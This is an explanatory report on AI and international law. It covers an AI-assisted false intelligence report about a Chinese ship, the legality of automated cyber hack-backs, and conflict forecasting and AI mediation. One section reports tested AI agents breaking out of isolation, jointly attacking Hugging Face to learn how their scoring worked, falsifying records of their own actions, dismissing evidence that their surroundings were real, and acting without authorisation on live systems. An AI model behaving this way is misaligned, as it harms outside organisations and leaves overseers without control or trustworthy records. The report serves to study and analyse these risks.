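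That benefit depends on what leaders ask the software. If they ask whether they would win, it may discourage a reckless war but encourage an unlawful one that looks easy. Harper accepts this and warns that expansionist states could use AI to identify where victory is possible. Erskine's argument is still a prediction about how leaders will behave, since no war is known to have begun because of an AI forecast. Experiments in which people deferred to AI advice give the prediction some support, but the participants decided alone, whereas a head of government has advisers and rivals who may object.

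Leaving the final decision to use force to humans would not remove the risk of relying too heavily on AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that AI must never replace human judgement in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The article warns that AI elsewhere in the command system may still give leaders false confidence in the information they use to make that decision.

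### The false report on a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an AI-assisted mistake nearly caused an armed operation. An intelligence report circulated across the US military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

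The error began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), a special operations analyst entered this information into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and sent it out.

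Acting on the report, the US military planned to intercept the ship, four people told CNN. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said that military aircraft were already in the air, according to the passage that Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces. Officials examined the report more closely only just before the operation, and discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation and the ship continued its voyage, as The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* recounts.

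A late human check stopped the boarding. It is unclear what prompted the check, but it does not seem to have been a routine safeguard. CNN's sources said that agencies have each adopted their own AI tools and share no rules for checking the output (Ornedo, 2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). They also said that similar errors had happened before.

The officers depended too much on AI, apparently without knowing that it was involved. This differs slightly from the over-dependence Erskine describes, because they did not knowingly hand responsibility to a machine. They trusted a familiar type of document, for which an analyst has normally weighed the sources. The chatbot's answer also drew on both public and secret information, which could make one unsupported inference look like agreement between two kinds of source.

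The evidence for all this comes from unnamed people. A Defense Department official told Ornedo that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot invented a connection or misread an ambiguous item, such as a pump with both civilian and nuclear uses. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The second remark is a judgement about how China would have reacted to a boarding, which might have led to nothing worse than a diplomatic protest. Three Democratic senators have called for the inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

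People have made a very similar mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US forces followed it for weeks. China eventually agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, and the inspectors found no such chemicals. The intelligence was also wrong in this case, but the two governments tested it by a method both had accepted.

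### Could US forces have boarded the ship lawfully?

Even if the report had been true, it would not have given the United States a right of self-defence against China. Carrying components is not an armed attack, just as supplying rebels with weapons was not one in the Nicaragua case. US forces would have needed another legal basis for stopping the ship.

In peacetime, a ship on the high seas is generally under the authority of the state whose flag it flies. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a foreign warship board it without that state's consent only on a few grounds, such as suspected piracy, slave trading or statelessness. Suspected nuclear cargo is not one of these grounds. The United States has not joined the convention but accepts these rules as customary law. If the suspicion behind a boarding proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to arouse it, the convention entitles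 the ship to compensation.

Permission to board a ship therefore depends more on its flag than on its owner. Many Chinese-owned ships fly the flags of other countries, including Panama and Liberia, which have agreements with Washington for boarding ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. To board a ship under China's flag, US officials would have had to ask Beijing for permission.

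Even when a search finds the suspected cargo, a state may lack clear authority to seize it. In December 2002 Spanish forces stopped the So San, a ship from North Korea that was flying no flag, and found Scud missiles hidden under bags of cement. The United States let the ship go on to Yemen because it had clear authority to search the ship but not to seize the missiles.

War gives states wider powers. A state at war may stop and search neutral merchant ships outside neutral waters if it has reasonable grounds to suspect they are carrying contraband, meaning goods useful for war that are bound for the enemy. In 1986, during the Iran-Iraq war, Britain accepted that Iran could do this to a British merchant ship in self-defence. To use this power against the Chinese ship, the United States would have needed reason to think the cargo was bound for Iran.

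A search can be lawful even if it finds nothing, because its purpose is to test a suspicion. A false report is therefore less legally damaging here than it would be as grounds for a missile strike. But the suspicion must still be reasonable, and a chatbot's unverified inference is a poor basis for it. Officials found the mistake shortly before the boarding by examining the report, so the military evidently had the means to check it. If the crew had resisted and someone had been killed, China could have claimed that the United States had attacked one of its ships. In Oil Platforms, the Court treated the missile strike on the Sea Isle City as a possible ground for self-defence if the United States had proved its case.

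### How often do language models guess?

In recent tests, leading models differed widely in how often they answered questions they should have declined. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions and, among those a model does not answer correctly, measures the share it answered wrongly rather than declined.

A model with a high rate can still give mostly correct answers. Suppose a model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 60 per cent of the other 30. It gives 18 wrong answers and declines 12 times, so about one in five of its answers is wrong. With a rate of 10 per cent, a model that knew just as much would give 3 wrong answers and decline 27 times.

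The rate is also not the probability that an intelligence report is false. Analysts usually give a model documents to interpret, while the test consists of factual questions with settled answers. Good documents should reduce guessing, but intelligence files can be incomplete, badly translated or deliberately misleading, and a model that admits when it doesn't know a fact may still misread them. The answer also depends on how the question is worded. An analyst who asks whether a cargo could be part of a nuclear programme may get a different answer from one who asks what the cargo is. It is also not known which model the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial or government product.

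The measurements undermine the assumption that a fluent, definite answer is well grounded. To know how far to trust such answers about ships' cargoes, an intelligence agency would have to test its own system on past cargoes whose contents inspectors later confirmed, including many harmless ones that looked suspicious on paper.

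## What happens to the law when cyber responses are automated?

A state can let software block attacks on its own network with little legal risk. Letting software strike back at a computer abroad is riskier, because the legality of the strike depends on several questions that can rarely be settled in seconds, especially which state is responsible for the attack. If any of the answers is wrong, the defending state may break international law, even if it was really attacked and its officials acted in good faith.

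### Blocking an attack and striking back

Passive cyber defence stays inside the defended network. For example, a firewall drops suspicious traffic, or antivirus software isolates an infected laptop. Active defence reaches outside the network. Its most aggressive form is the hack-back, in which the defender enters or disables the computer the attack seems to come from. Firewalls and anomaly detectors already run automatically, Stroppa notes in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, a paper for NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. The paper lists eight countries, including the United States, China and Russia, that are developing more autonomous systems.

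A state generally needs no legal justification for refusing traffic to its own computers. If its software blocks a harmless visitor, someone loses access for a while, but the state has normally breached no duty to another state. Stroppa thinks states could also cautiously automate some acts of retorsion, which are unfriendly but lawful. Software could slow an intruder down or lead it into a decoy system without anyone having to establish who was behind the intrusion. Entering the intruder's own system to collect evidence is riskier, since damaging data there could turn a lawful act into an unlawful one.

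### The conditions for countermeasures

A state that hacks back usually has to justify it as a countermeasure. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take, under certain conditions, to make another state stop a wrongful act. *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (Dias, 2024) gives the example of Costa Rica, where ransomware crippled the tax and customs systems in 2022. If another state was responsible, Costa Rica could have disabled the servers behind the attack or withheld payments it owed that state. But the attackers were criminal groups based in Russia, so Costa Rica would first have had to connect them to the Russian state or show that Russia had wrongly failed to stop them.

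The conditions come from articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, and governments dispute how much of this part is customary law. The main conditions are:

1. The target state has already committed a wrong against the responding state.
2. The responding state has called on it to stop or make amends.
3. The response is proportionate to the injury.
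4. The effects are reversible as far as possible, and the response ends once the other state complies.

A countermeasure may not involve force. Armed self-defence has its own, stricter conditions.

A 1928 arbitration shows how one misunderstanding can lead a state to fail several of these tests. In 1914 a German party met Portuguese troops at Naulilaa in Angola, and a confused exchange through a poor interpreter ended with three Germans dead. German forces attacked several Portuguese posts in response. The arbitrators held that Portugal had committed no wrong, that Germany had not sought redress before attacking, and that the reprisals were disproportionate.

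A response can also be disproportionate even when the first wrong is real. Hungary unlawfully abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river into its own canal. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that the diversion was disproportionate.

### An attack routed through a hospital

Suppose the intelligence service of one country, Belmar, attacks the electricity grid of another, Arden. To hide the attack's origin, the service routes it through a hospital server it has secretly taken over in a third country, Corvia. Arden's defensive software detects the intrusion, traces it to the server and disables the server 40 seconds after the first alert. The attack stops, but the hospital uses that server for laboratory results and has to send ambulances elsewhere for the next nine hours.

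| Step | Legal finding needed | Can software make it in 40 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the intrusion and block it | None | Not needed |
| Trace it to a computer | Which country the computer is in | Often |
| Attribute it to a state | That a state's own service ran it, or a group acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control | Rarely |
| Classify it | That it broke a rule owed to Arden | Only by applying a legal position that officials chose in advance |
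| Call on that state to stop | That the demand went to the right government | It can send a message, but leaves no time for an answer |
| Choose a measure | That it is proportionate, reversible where possible and not a use of force | Partly, if engineers have tested it on similar systems |
| Act on the other network | That it breaches no duty to a third state | Rarely, because the software cannot see what else depends on the computer |
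| End the response | That the wrong has stopped and the other state has made amends | The first part sometimes, the second hardly ever |

The tracing correctly identified the machine but did not answer the legal question of which state was behind the attack. In *The Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution*, Banks writes that identifying the machine has become easier, but identifying the state behind it remains hard. Arden's analysts might link the attack to Belmar weeks later from reused tools, intercepted messages or an informant. Better AI can shorten their analysis, but it cannot use evidence that nobody has collected yet.

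Canada's published position is that a state needs "reasonable grounds" to believe that the accused state was responsible before it acts. The position appears in a collection kept by the CCDCOE, the same NATO centre. Reasonable grounds do not remove the legal risk, though. According to the International Law Commission, a state that takes countermeasures may itself be responsible if its assessment turns out to be wrong. Dias notes suggestions that good faith might reduce that responsibility. If software attributed attacks correctly 95 per cent of the time and a state let it launch 200 countermeasures a year, about ten would hit the wrong state.

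The UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) let a state take urgent countermeasures without first giving notice or offering to negotiate, but the state must still call on the other side to stop. Dias counts at least five governments that would drop this requirement too in exceptional cases (the United States, Britain, Switzerland, Italy and Costa Rica) and concludes that this is not yet enough to change the rule. In Dias's view, the duty is also fairly light, since a general public condemnation may satisfy it and in an emergency the state might act immediately afterwards. Arden's software could send such a message in a second, but it would have sent it to Corvia, which had done nothing wrong and had no time to deny the accusation.

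Engineers can partly decide in advance how the software responds, for instance by having it disconnect a server rather than erase it. They cannot decide in advance whether a response is proportionate, because that depends on how serious the original wrong was and on what the response damages. Stroppa concludes that software cannot yet assess this. The paper predates the current generation of AI agents, some of which could probably work out from the server's contents that it belonged to a hospital. But they would have to look inside the server first, which is itself an intrusion, and 40 seconds might not be enough.

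### Which rules did Arden break, and what could it plead?

Corvia's most obvious complaint is that Arden violated its sovereignty by disabling a computer on its territory. Governments disagree about whether this is unlawful in itself. The African Union's common position of 2024 treats any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems in another state as unlawful. Germany does not count operations with negligible effects as violations. Britain has argued since 2018 that no specific rule of sovereignty forbids cyber operations that fall short of prohibited intervention, which requires coercion. Arden was not trying to coerce Corvia, so on the British view it may not have broken any rule of this kind. Arden's programmers can therefore only build their own government's view into the software, and Corvia need not accept that view.

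If a patient died in a diverted ambulance, Corvia could also invoke the right to life, though states dispute whether they owe human rights duties to people abroad whom they affect only through a network. Corvia might also argue that an operation with lethal effects was a use of force, which the law does not allow as a countermeasure.

Arden could plead that it was taking a countermeasure, but that defence would work only against Belmar. The International Law Commission explains that a countermeasure excuses a breach only towards the state that committed the original wrong. Third states must tolerate side effects that don't infringe their rights. If Arden had suspended a trade agreement with Belmar and a Corvian supplier had gone bankrupt as a result, Corvia would normally have no claim. Here, however, Arden acted directly on a hospital in Corvia.

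Arden might reply that Corvia had allowed attackers to use its territory. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. Lawyers call this a duty of due diligence. Germany, France and the Netherlands accept that it binds states in cyberspace, while the United States, Britain and Israel doubt that it has become a binding rule there. Even if it has, Arden would have to show that Corvia knew about the hijacked server, or perhaps should have known, and failed to take reasonable steps. Nobody had told Corvia about the server, though a telephone call to its cyber emergency team would have informed it, and the team might then have removed the intruder without cutting off the laboratory.

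Necessity fits the facts better because it requires neither a prior wrong nor an identified attacker. Under Article 25, in the UN General Assembly text, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state it affects. An electricity grid is clearly an essential interest, but so is a working hospital. If Arden could have protected the grid by blocking traffic from the server, disabling the server was not the only way and the plea fails. Arden would have a better case if the attack was about to cause a long blackout, blocking traffic could not have stopped it, and the hospital had lost little.

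A state also cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation, so Corvia would ask whether Arden had left known faults in the grid's defences. According to Stroppa, France regards necessity as a political decision that a government must take case by case. On that view, Arden's government could not use a standing instruction to delegate the decision to software.

Even if its plea of necessity succeeds, Arden could have to pay for the damage, since the articles leave the question of compensation open. Arden could try to recover the money from Belmar if it ever proved who was behind the attack. If the plea fails, most governments that have taken a position on sovereignty would consider Corvia wronged and entitled to take countermeasures of its own against Arden. If Corvia's defences are automated too, they might hit back within another 40 seconds, before anyone has considered whether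 Arden's plea is valid.

### What AI agents did in tests

In 2026, AI agents from several companies entered real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. The largest incident involved OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 agents had worked out how to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. In July, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, and agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their tasks.

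The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records METR evaluated contained falsifications, all of them small. A government accused of an unlawful hack-back would need such records to find out what its software had done.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed that it was part of the exercise. Another model published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed, and explained away strong evidence that its surroundings were real. When Anthropic showed the same evidence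 to other copies of this model without the task's earlier history, they were much more likely to treat it as a sign of a real system. This looks much like the "scenario fulfillment" that investigators suspected aboard the USS Vincennes. An agent told to disable a hostile server might similarly dismiss patient records on it as a disguise.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. As is standard in these tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards built into its released versions, and Anthropic believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents. A state could not rely on either protection for a hack-back agent, because the agent's job is to break into systems on the internet. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, the model responsible was willing to take severely harmful action about 80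 per cent of the time. Two newer models were willing to do so about 30 per cent of the time, which is still far too often for software acting on a state's behalf.

Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so speed does not explain why nobody intervened. Anthropic identified the fourth incident, from January, only in August. A state that discovers its own breach seven months later has lost the chance to stop it and may find the damage hard to repair.

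These companies were running their own tests, and private conduct does not normally count as the act of a state. The UK AI Security Institute's conduct does count, because it is part of the British government. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the institute deliberately gave a Claude model access to the live internet during its own testing, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. If a government's agent damaged a computer abroad in this way, the government could not avoid responsibility by showing that nobody had ordered the damage.

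### Is only automation fast enough?

Attackers already use AI agents, which is the best argument for automating the defence. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation that misused Claude. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), a news report, says that AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the intrusion work against about 30 organisations, and that Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. An official who has to read each alert cannot keep up with an attack like this. Yet even a correct attribution would not by itself have allowed the victims' governments to hack back, because a countermeasure requires a prior breach of international law, which does not clearly prohibit spying as such.

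Defenders of automated responses also argue that the rules suit slower disputes. Dias reports that Finland notes a state may be able to attribute a hostile operation only after it has ended, although countermeasures should normally be taken while the wrongful act is continuing. If so, states can rarely use their right to take countermeasures in time. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, accepts that autonomous software lacks contextual judgement but argues that a broad ban would give the initiative to states that break the law. Margulies would instead require states to take feasible precautions and to help with repairs when a response causes damage.

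The need for speed justifies automatic blocking but seldom justifies a hack-back as well. Arden needed to keep the attack away from its grid, and a block might have done that just as quickly. Blocking does fail against some attacks, such as a flood of traffic large enough to fill a network's outside connection before any firewall can inspect it. But such floods often come from thousands of hijacked devices in many countries, and an automatic counterattack on all of them could repeat Arden's mistake many times. Telecommunications companies can often filter the traffic before it reaches the network.

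A state that still wants an automatic countermeasure can do most of the legal work beforehand. Suppose Belmar has attacked Arden's grid every week for months. Arden's analysts have attributed the campaign, its government has publicly demanded that Belmar stop, and its engineers have tested a reversible way to disable one server in Belmar that only the attackers use. Dias suggests that closely linked operations by the same state may count as a single continuing wrong, and that an earlier demand can cover them. The software then only has to recognise another attack from that server, and Arden can measure its error rate.

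One national position in the CCDCOE collection rejects preparation that involves planting "logic bombs", hidden code that can cause damage later, in another state's networks before that state has done anything wrong. Someone also has to keep checking who uses the server. If Belmar's service gives up the server in June and a clinic rents it in July, a list last checked in May will still mark it as hostile. The US target database similarly still listed the Minab school as part of a naval base.

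## Can AI forecasts support preventive diplomacy?

AI forecasts can help diplomats decide where to look, and a false alarm does far less harm in diplomacy than in a government's decision about whether to attack. But today's systems are mainly good at predicting that existing violence will continue. They are much worse at predicting a first outbreak, when preventive diplomacy could achieve most, and their forecasts don't show a mediator what the two sides might agree on.

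### What the UN Charter asks for

Preventive diplomacy rests mainly on two articles of the UN Charter. Article 33 obliges the parties to a dangerous dispute to seek a peaceful settlement, and lets the Security Council call on them to do so. Article 99 lets the Secretary-General bring to the Council any matter that "in his opinion" may threaten international peace. Dag Hammarskjöld used this power over the Congo in 1960, and António Guterres used it over Gaza in December 2023.

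Neither article requires proof that a war is coming, so even a weak forecast can be reason enough to act. But action under Article 99 depends on the Secretary-General's own opinion. A high forecast score may be a good reason to study a country, but it cannot replace that study.

States also have to make a real effort to settle disputes. In Georgia v. Russia (2011), the International Court of Justice held that a treaty requiring negotiation before a case could go to court called for at least a genuine attempt to discuss the dispute with the other side to resolve it. A government that cancelled talks because a model estimated a 10 per cent chance of success would not have made that attempt.

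### How VIEWS turns reports of deaths into forecasts

The best-known public system is VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run. It publishes monthly forecasts up to three years ahead. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, describe its data and how they score forecasts, and a model by Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, shows how the prediction itself can work:

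1. Researchers at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program collect reports of deaths in armed conflict, mostly from news media, and record where and when each event happened and their best estimate of the toll.
2. VIEWS adds up the deaths for each country and month. In Africa and the Middle East it also does so for squares about 55 kilometres across. It combines these totals with data on population, geography, climate and the economy.
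3. A first model estimates whether anyone will die in a given square in a given month. A second, trained only on violent cases, estimates how many.
4. The system produces an expected number of deaths or, in newer models, a probability for each possible toll.

Newer forecasts that give probabilities for different death tolls matter because a single average can hide the danger. A 1 per cent chance of 120 deaths and a 60 per cent chance of two deaths both average 1.2 deaths, but only the first involves a possible massacre.

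Hegre and colleagues score such forecasts by how far the predicted probabilities lie from what happened, with lower scores being better. They illustrate this with two forecasts:

| Forecast | Score if nobody dies | Score if 101 people die |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of no deaths, 10% chance of 101 | 1.01 | 81.81 |
| 50% chance of no deaths, 50% chance of 120 | 30 | 30 |

If the two outcomes were equally common, the forecast of higher risk would have the better (lower) average score, 30 against about 41. But 87 per cent of country-months in the data have no deaths. If the other 13 per cent all had 101 deaths, the forecast of lower risk would average about 11.5 and score much better than the other. An overall score therefore depends heavily on how well a model predicts quiet months, so a diplomat worried about a new war needs a separate score for outbreaks.

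### Continuing wars and new ones

VIEWS projected that Ukraine, Palestine/Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria would have the most battle deaths in 2026, according to ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026*. Someone who follows the news closely might have named most of the same countries, because large wars tend to last more than a year. The five did not include Iran, where war broke out in February. Iran may still have fewer battle deaths than any of the five, so the omission is not necessarily an error, but the list gave diplomats no reason to look there.

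Most of the accuracy of conflict forecasts comes from data on past violence. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) tested a model that used only patterns of earlier violence, and only the best combined version of the VIEWS forecasting system beat it, by a small margin. Given one violent case and one peaceful one, the model would rate the violent case as riskier about 93 per cent of the time. Its average precision, which is roughly the share of warnings that prove right, was only 27 per cent. The second figure is much lower because violence is so rare in any one grid square and month. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), also using only past violence, reached an average precision of about 30 per cent for conflicts involving a state. For attacks on civilians it reached 16 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for a 2020 version of VIEWS.

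*Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* explains that forecasters call predicting outbreaks in countries without recent violence the "hard problem". In an earlier VIEWS competition, a model that always predicted no change beat most entries on common measures. Hegre and colleagues add that even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks of fighting in peaceful places. Mittermaier and colleagues conclude that current systems are much better at identifying places at risk than at predicting when violence will erupt. Their own models beat simple benchmarks up to a year ahead, most clearly in countries that already had violence.

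News text is the most promising remedy, because newspapers may report rising tension before anyone dies. Mueller and Rauh trained a model on more than four million articles to forecast conflict this way, and the dataset paper finds that text significantly improves predictions in these hard cases.

Forecasts can also be too broad within a war zone. In the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares along the border between Kenya and Somalia, but only seven of the squares reached that level. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) uses this example to promote a rival model, which predicted eight such squares, so the example may not be typical. Still, the VIEWS map would have been of limited use to an envoy with time to visit only a few districts.

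### AI forecasters against professionals

Forecasting bots built on language models search the news, reason about a question and give a probability. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares teams of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters. In spring 2026 the professionals led by 1.25 points per question over 99 shared questions, down from about 20 points a year earlier. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead then shrank to 0.26 points, which is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on a separate test.

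The spring questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by 15 March. Others were about geopolitics, but all had definite answers within a few months. Some diplomatic questions do too, such as whether a ceasefire will last until June or a parliament will ratify a border agreement by a set date. For those, a ministry could now reasonably consult a well-tested bot alongside its own analysts.

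To prevent a war, a ministry may also want to know whether a quiet province will be at war in two years, even where few journalists work and an AI forecaster has little to read. It may also want to know whether sending an envoy would reduce the danger. Nobody can score that forecast properly, because the ministry sees only the outcome of the choice it makes. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its *Not So Fast* rightly argues that the short horizon of Metaculus questions limits what anyone can conclude from them.

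### How following the score can do harm

Suppose 20 people die in each of two districts. One has a radio station and a mobile network, and reporters record 18 of the deaths. In the other, soldiers have cut the roads, and reporters record only three. The model will treat the second district as much calmer. Testing will not reveal the mistake, because researchers score the model against the same records it uses as input, so a model that predicts three recorded deaths there gets an excellent score. Mittermaier and colleagues note that it is often hard to establish what share of violence is reported. A diplomat who treats a forecast of little violence as evidence of peace is over-dependent on the forecast, particularly if the embassy has stopped sending people to check.

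If monitors and mediators go where scores are high, they will report more events there, which may help raise the next forecast and can widen the gap with places that get less attention. How far this happens is unknown, since even the makers of VIEWS cannot see what users do with it. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to a UN-hosted fund, notes that the British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts for internal planning but rarely explain how because of political sensitivities.

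One planned fund would use forecasts to trigger spending automatically. PRIO is working on it with the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The fund would pay for early action against food crises, with VIEWS forecasts built into its decision rules as far as feasible. It had not launched when PRIO wrote its report. Under an automatic rule, gaps in the data would affect which districts get money, unless someone could also release funds for a district that looks calm only because nobody is reporting from it.

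A published warning can also change what it predicts. If a forecast gives a province a 60 per cent chance of fighting, the government might open talks with local leaders, or it might send troops and provoke the fighting. Traders might move their stock out, leaving young men without work. If talks succeed, the forecast looks like a false alarm and the diplomats get little credit. GESDA's *Predicting the onset of armed conflict* raises this problem and notes that forecasts based purely on data offer no guidance on how to intervene.

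That lack of guidance is a serious limitation in negotiations. If a score rises because of last year's deaths and a poor economy, a mediator can hardly ask either side for a concession that would address it. An analyst who reports that a militia has gone unpaid for four months, or that herders have lost access to a well, gives the parties something to discuss. Harper makes a related argument using the example of Aceh, in Indonesia. In May 2004, many analysts expected the army to defeat the separatists. The tsunami that December killed more than 100,000 people in Aceh, the government let in foreign aid, the separatists declared a ceasefire, and the two sides signed a peace agreement within ten months. A model trained on 30 years of fighting would probably have predicted more fighting. But human analysts had also expected a military victory, so Aceh shows the value of acting on an opportunity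 for peace more than it shows that people are good at forecasting one.

### Digital dialogues in Yemen and Libya

Mediators also use AI to hear from people outside the negotiations. The UN's political affairs department works with Remesh, a company whose platform lets participants answer questions in their own words and react to other people's answers. Such platforms use machine learning to find shared views in the responses, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a paper by Tessler and ten colleagues.

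The UN envoy for Yemen held the first of these consultations in 2020 with more than 500 Yemenis, a third of them women, according to *AI & Peacemaking*. The UN mission in Libya has also held such consultations, and they have taken place in more than 20 contexts so far, according to *Practical Guidance for Digital Inclusion* (2026) by CMI, a Finnish mediation organisation. CMI has used WhatsApp chatbots to consult young Yemenis, who could reply by voice message in their own dialect.

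Up to 1,000 people can take part in a consultation at once, anonymously and in their own dialect, so it reaches many who could not safely attend a meeting. It is harder to say whether such a consultation has changed a settlement, and armed leaders can still ignore a view that 80 per cent of participants share. At a session run by UNRCCA, the UN's preventive diplomacy centre for Central Asia, officials presented Libya as a case in which the findings can support constitutional work. This claim is modest and comes from the organisation running the programme.

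### The Habermas Machine

The largest experiment on AI mediation tested Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and built to write statements that a divided group could endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in Science in 2024, describes experiments with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. Participants in small groups each wrote an opinion on a public question. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted which one the members would like best. The members criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it.

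Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of non-professional human mediators about 56 per cent of the time, a consistent but modest preference, and their views moved closer together afterwards. None of the participants commanded an army or had lost relatives to another member's side. In January 2026 Tessler and colleagues wrote that AI-mediated deliberation still needed empirical, technical and theoretical advances, and they were discussing citizens' debates, not peace talks.

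Critics also question whether agreement was the right thing to measure. An article in Communications of the ACM argues that disagreement and emotion help people understand one another's values, and that a system optimising for agreement loses this benefit. Palomo Hernández (2025) objects in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the machine gives people a secondary role. These objections matter more in a peace process, because former enemies have to deal with each other after the mediator leaves. If both delegations approve a machine-written text separately, without ever arguing about what the words require, it may fail at the first dispute over its meaning.

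### Consent, impartiality and confidentiality

AI tools affect consent, impartiality and confidentiality in mediation. A mediator cannot compel the parties, so they have to accept both the mediator and the method. UN guidance from 2012 lists consent and impartiality among the fundamentals of mediation and treats confidentiality as helping to earn consent.

Parties who accept an envoy have not necessarily agreed to let software analyse what they submit. To make an informed choice, they need to know which system the envoy uses, who operates it and what it stores. A party that learns halfway through the talks that a foreign company's model drafted the compromise text may withdraw, even if the text is fair. Members of the public who join a consultation need similar information because, as CMI warns, armed parties may monitor participants and retaliate. CMI recommends anonymous platforms that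 do not track IP addresses, but notes that anonymity can let in people who want to wreck the process.

An AI tool can seem impartial simply because it is a machine. MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a letter to Science in which Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this concern about the Habermas Machine. They argued that participants' trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices, such as how the system ranks statements. Suppose a consultation includes 70 northerners and 30 southerners. A statement that every northerner likes and every southerner rejects has 70 per cent approval. A statement that 60 per cent of each group accepts scores lower but is a much better basis for peace. Choosing the ranking rule is therefore a political decision, and the parties should be able to contest it. Translation can also favour one side if the software handles the capital's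 dialect better than a rural one. The UN's political affairs department (DPPA) has helped build a collection of texts in Iraqi, Yemeni, Sudanese and Libyan dialects, which may reduce that problem.

Confidentiality is hardest to protect in private meetings, where a party may tell the mediator the least it would accept. If the mediator's assistant types that position into an outside company's chatbot to test a draft, the company then holds a valuable secret that a court or intelligence agency might obtain. Running the system on the mediator's own servers reduces the danger, but the secret could still be revealed if the same system drafts proposals for both sides and one side's private position influences the text offered to the other.

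### Warning and political will

Many failures to prevent conflict had little to do with a lack of warning. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, told UN headquarters about hidden weapons and an informant's fear that extremists planned to exterminate Tutsis. Headquarters refused to let him seize the weapons, and the genocide began in April. *Promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting* cites the apathy before the genocide as a failure to respond, but adds that a later evaluation found the UN's structures for collecting and analysing information poorly developed. Better analysis might have made the warning harder to dismiss, but it could not have supplied the troops that governments were unwilling to send.

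The UN acted early in Macedonia, deploying peacekeepers in 1992 before any fighting. In February 1999, shortly after Macedonia recognised Taiwan, China vetoed an extension of the mission. An armed conflict broke out two years later. A more accurate forecast would not have changed China's vote, though nobody can prove that the peacekeepers would have prevented the conflict.

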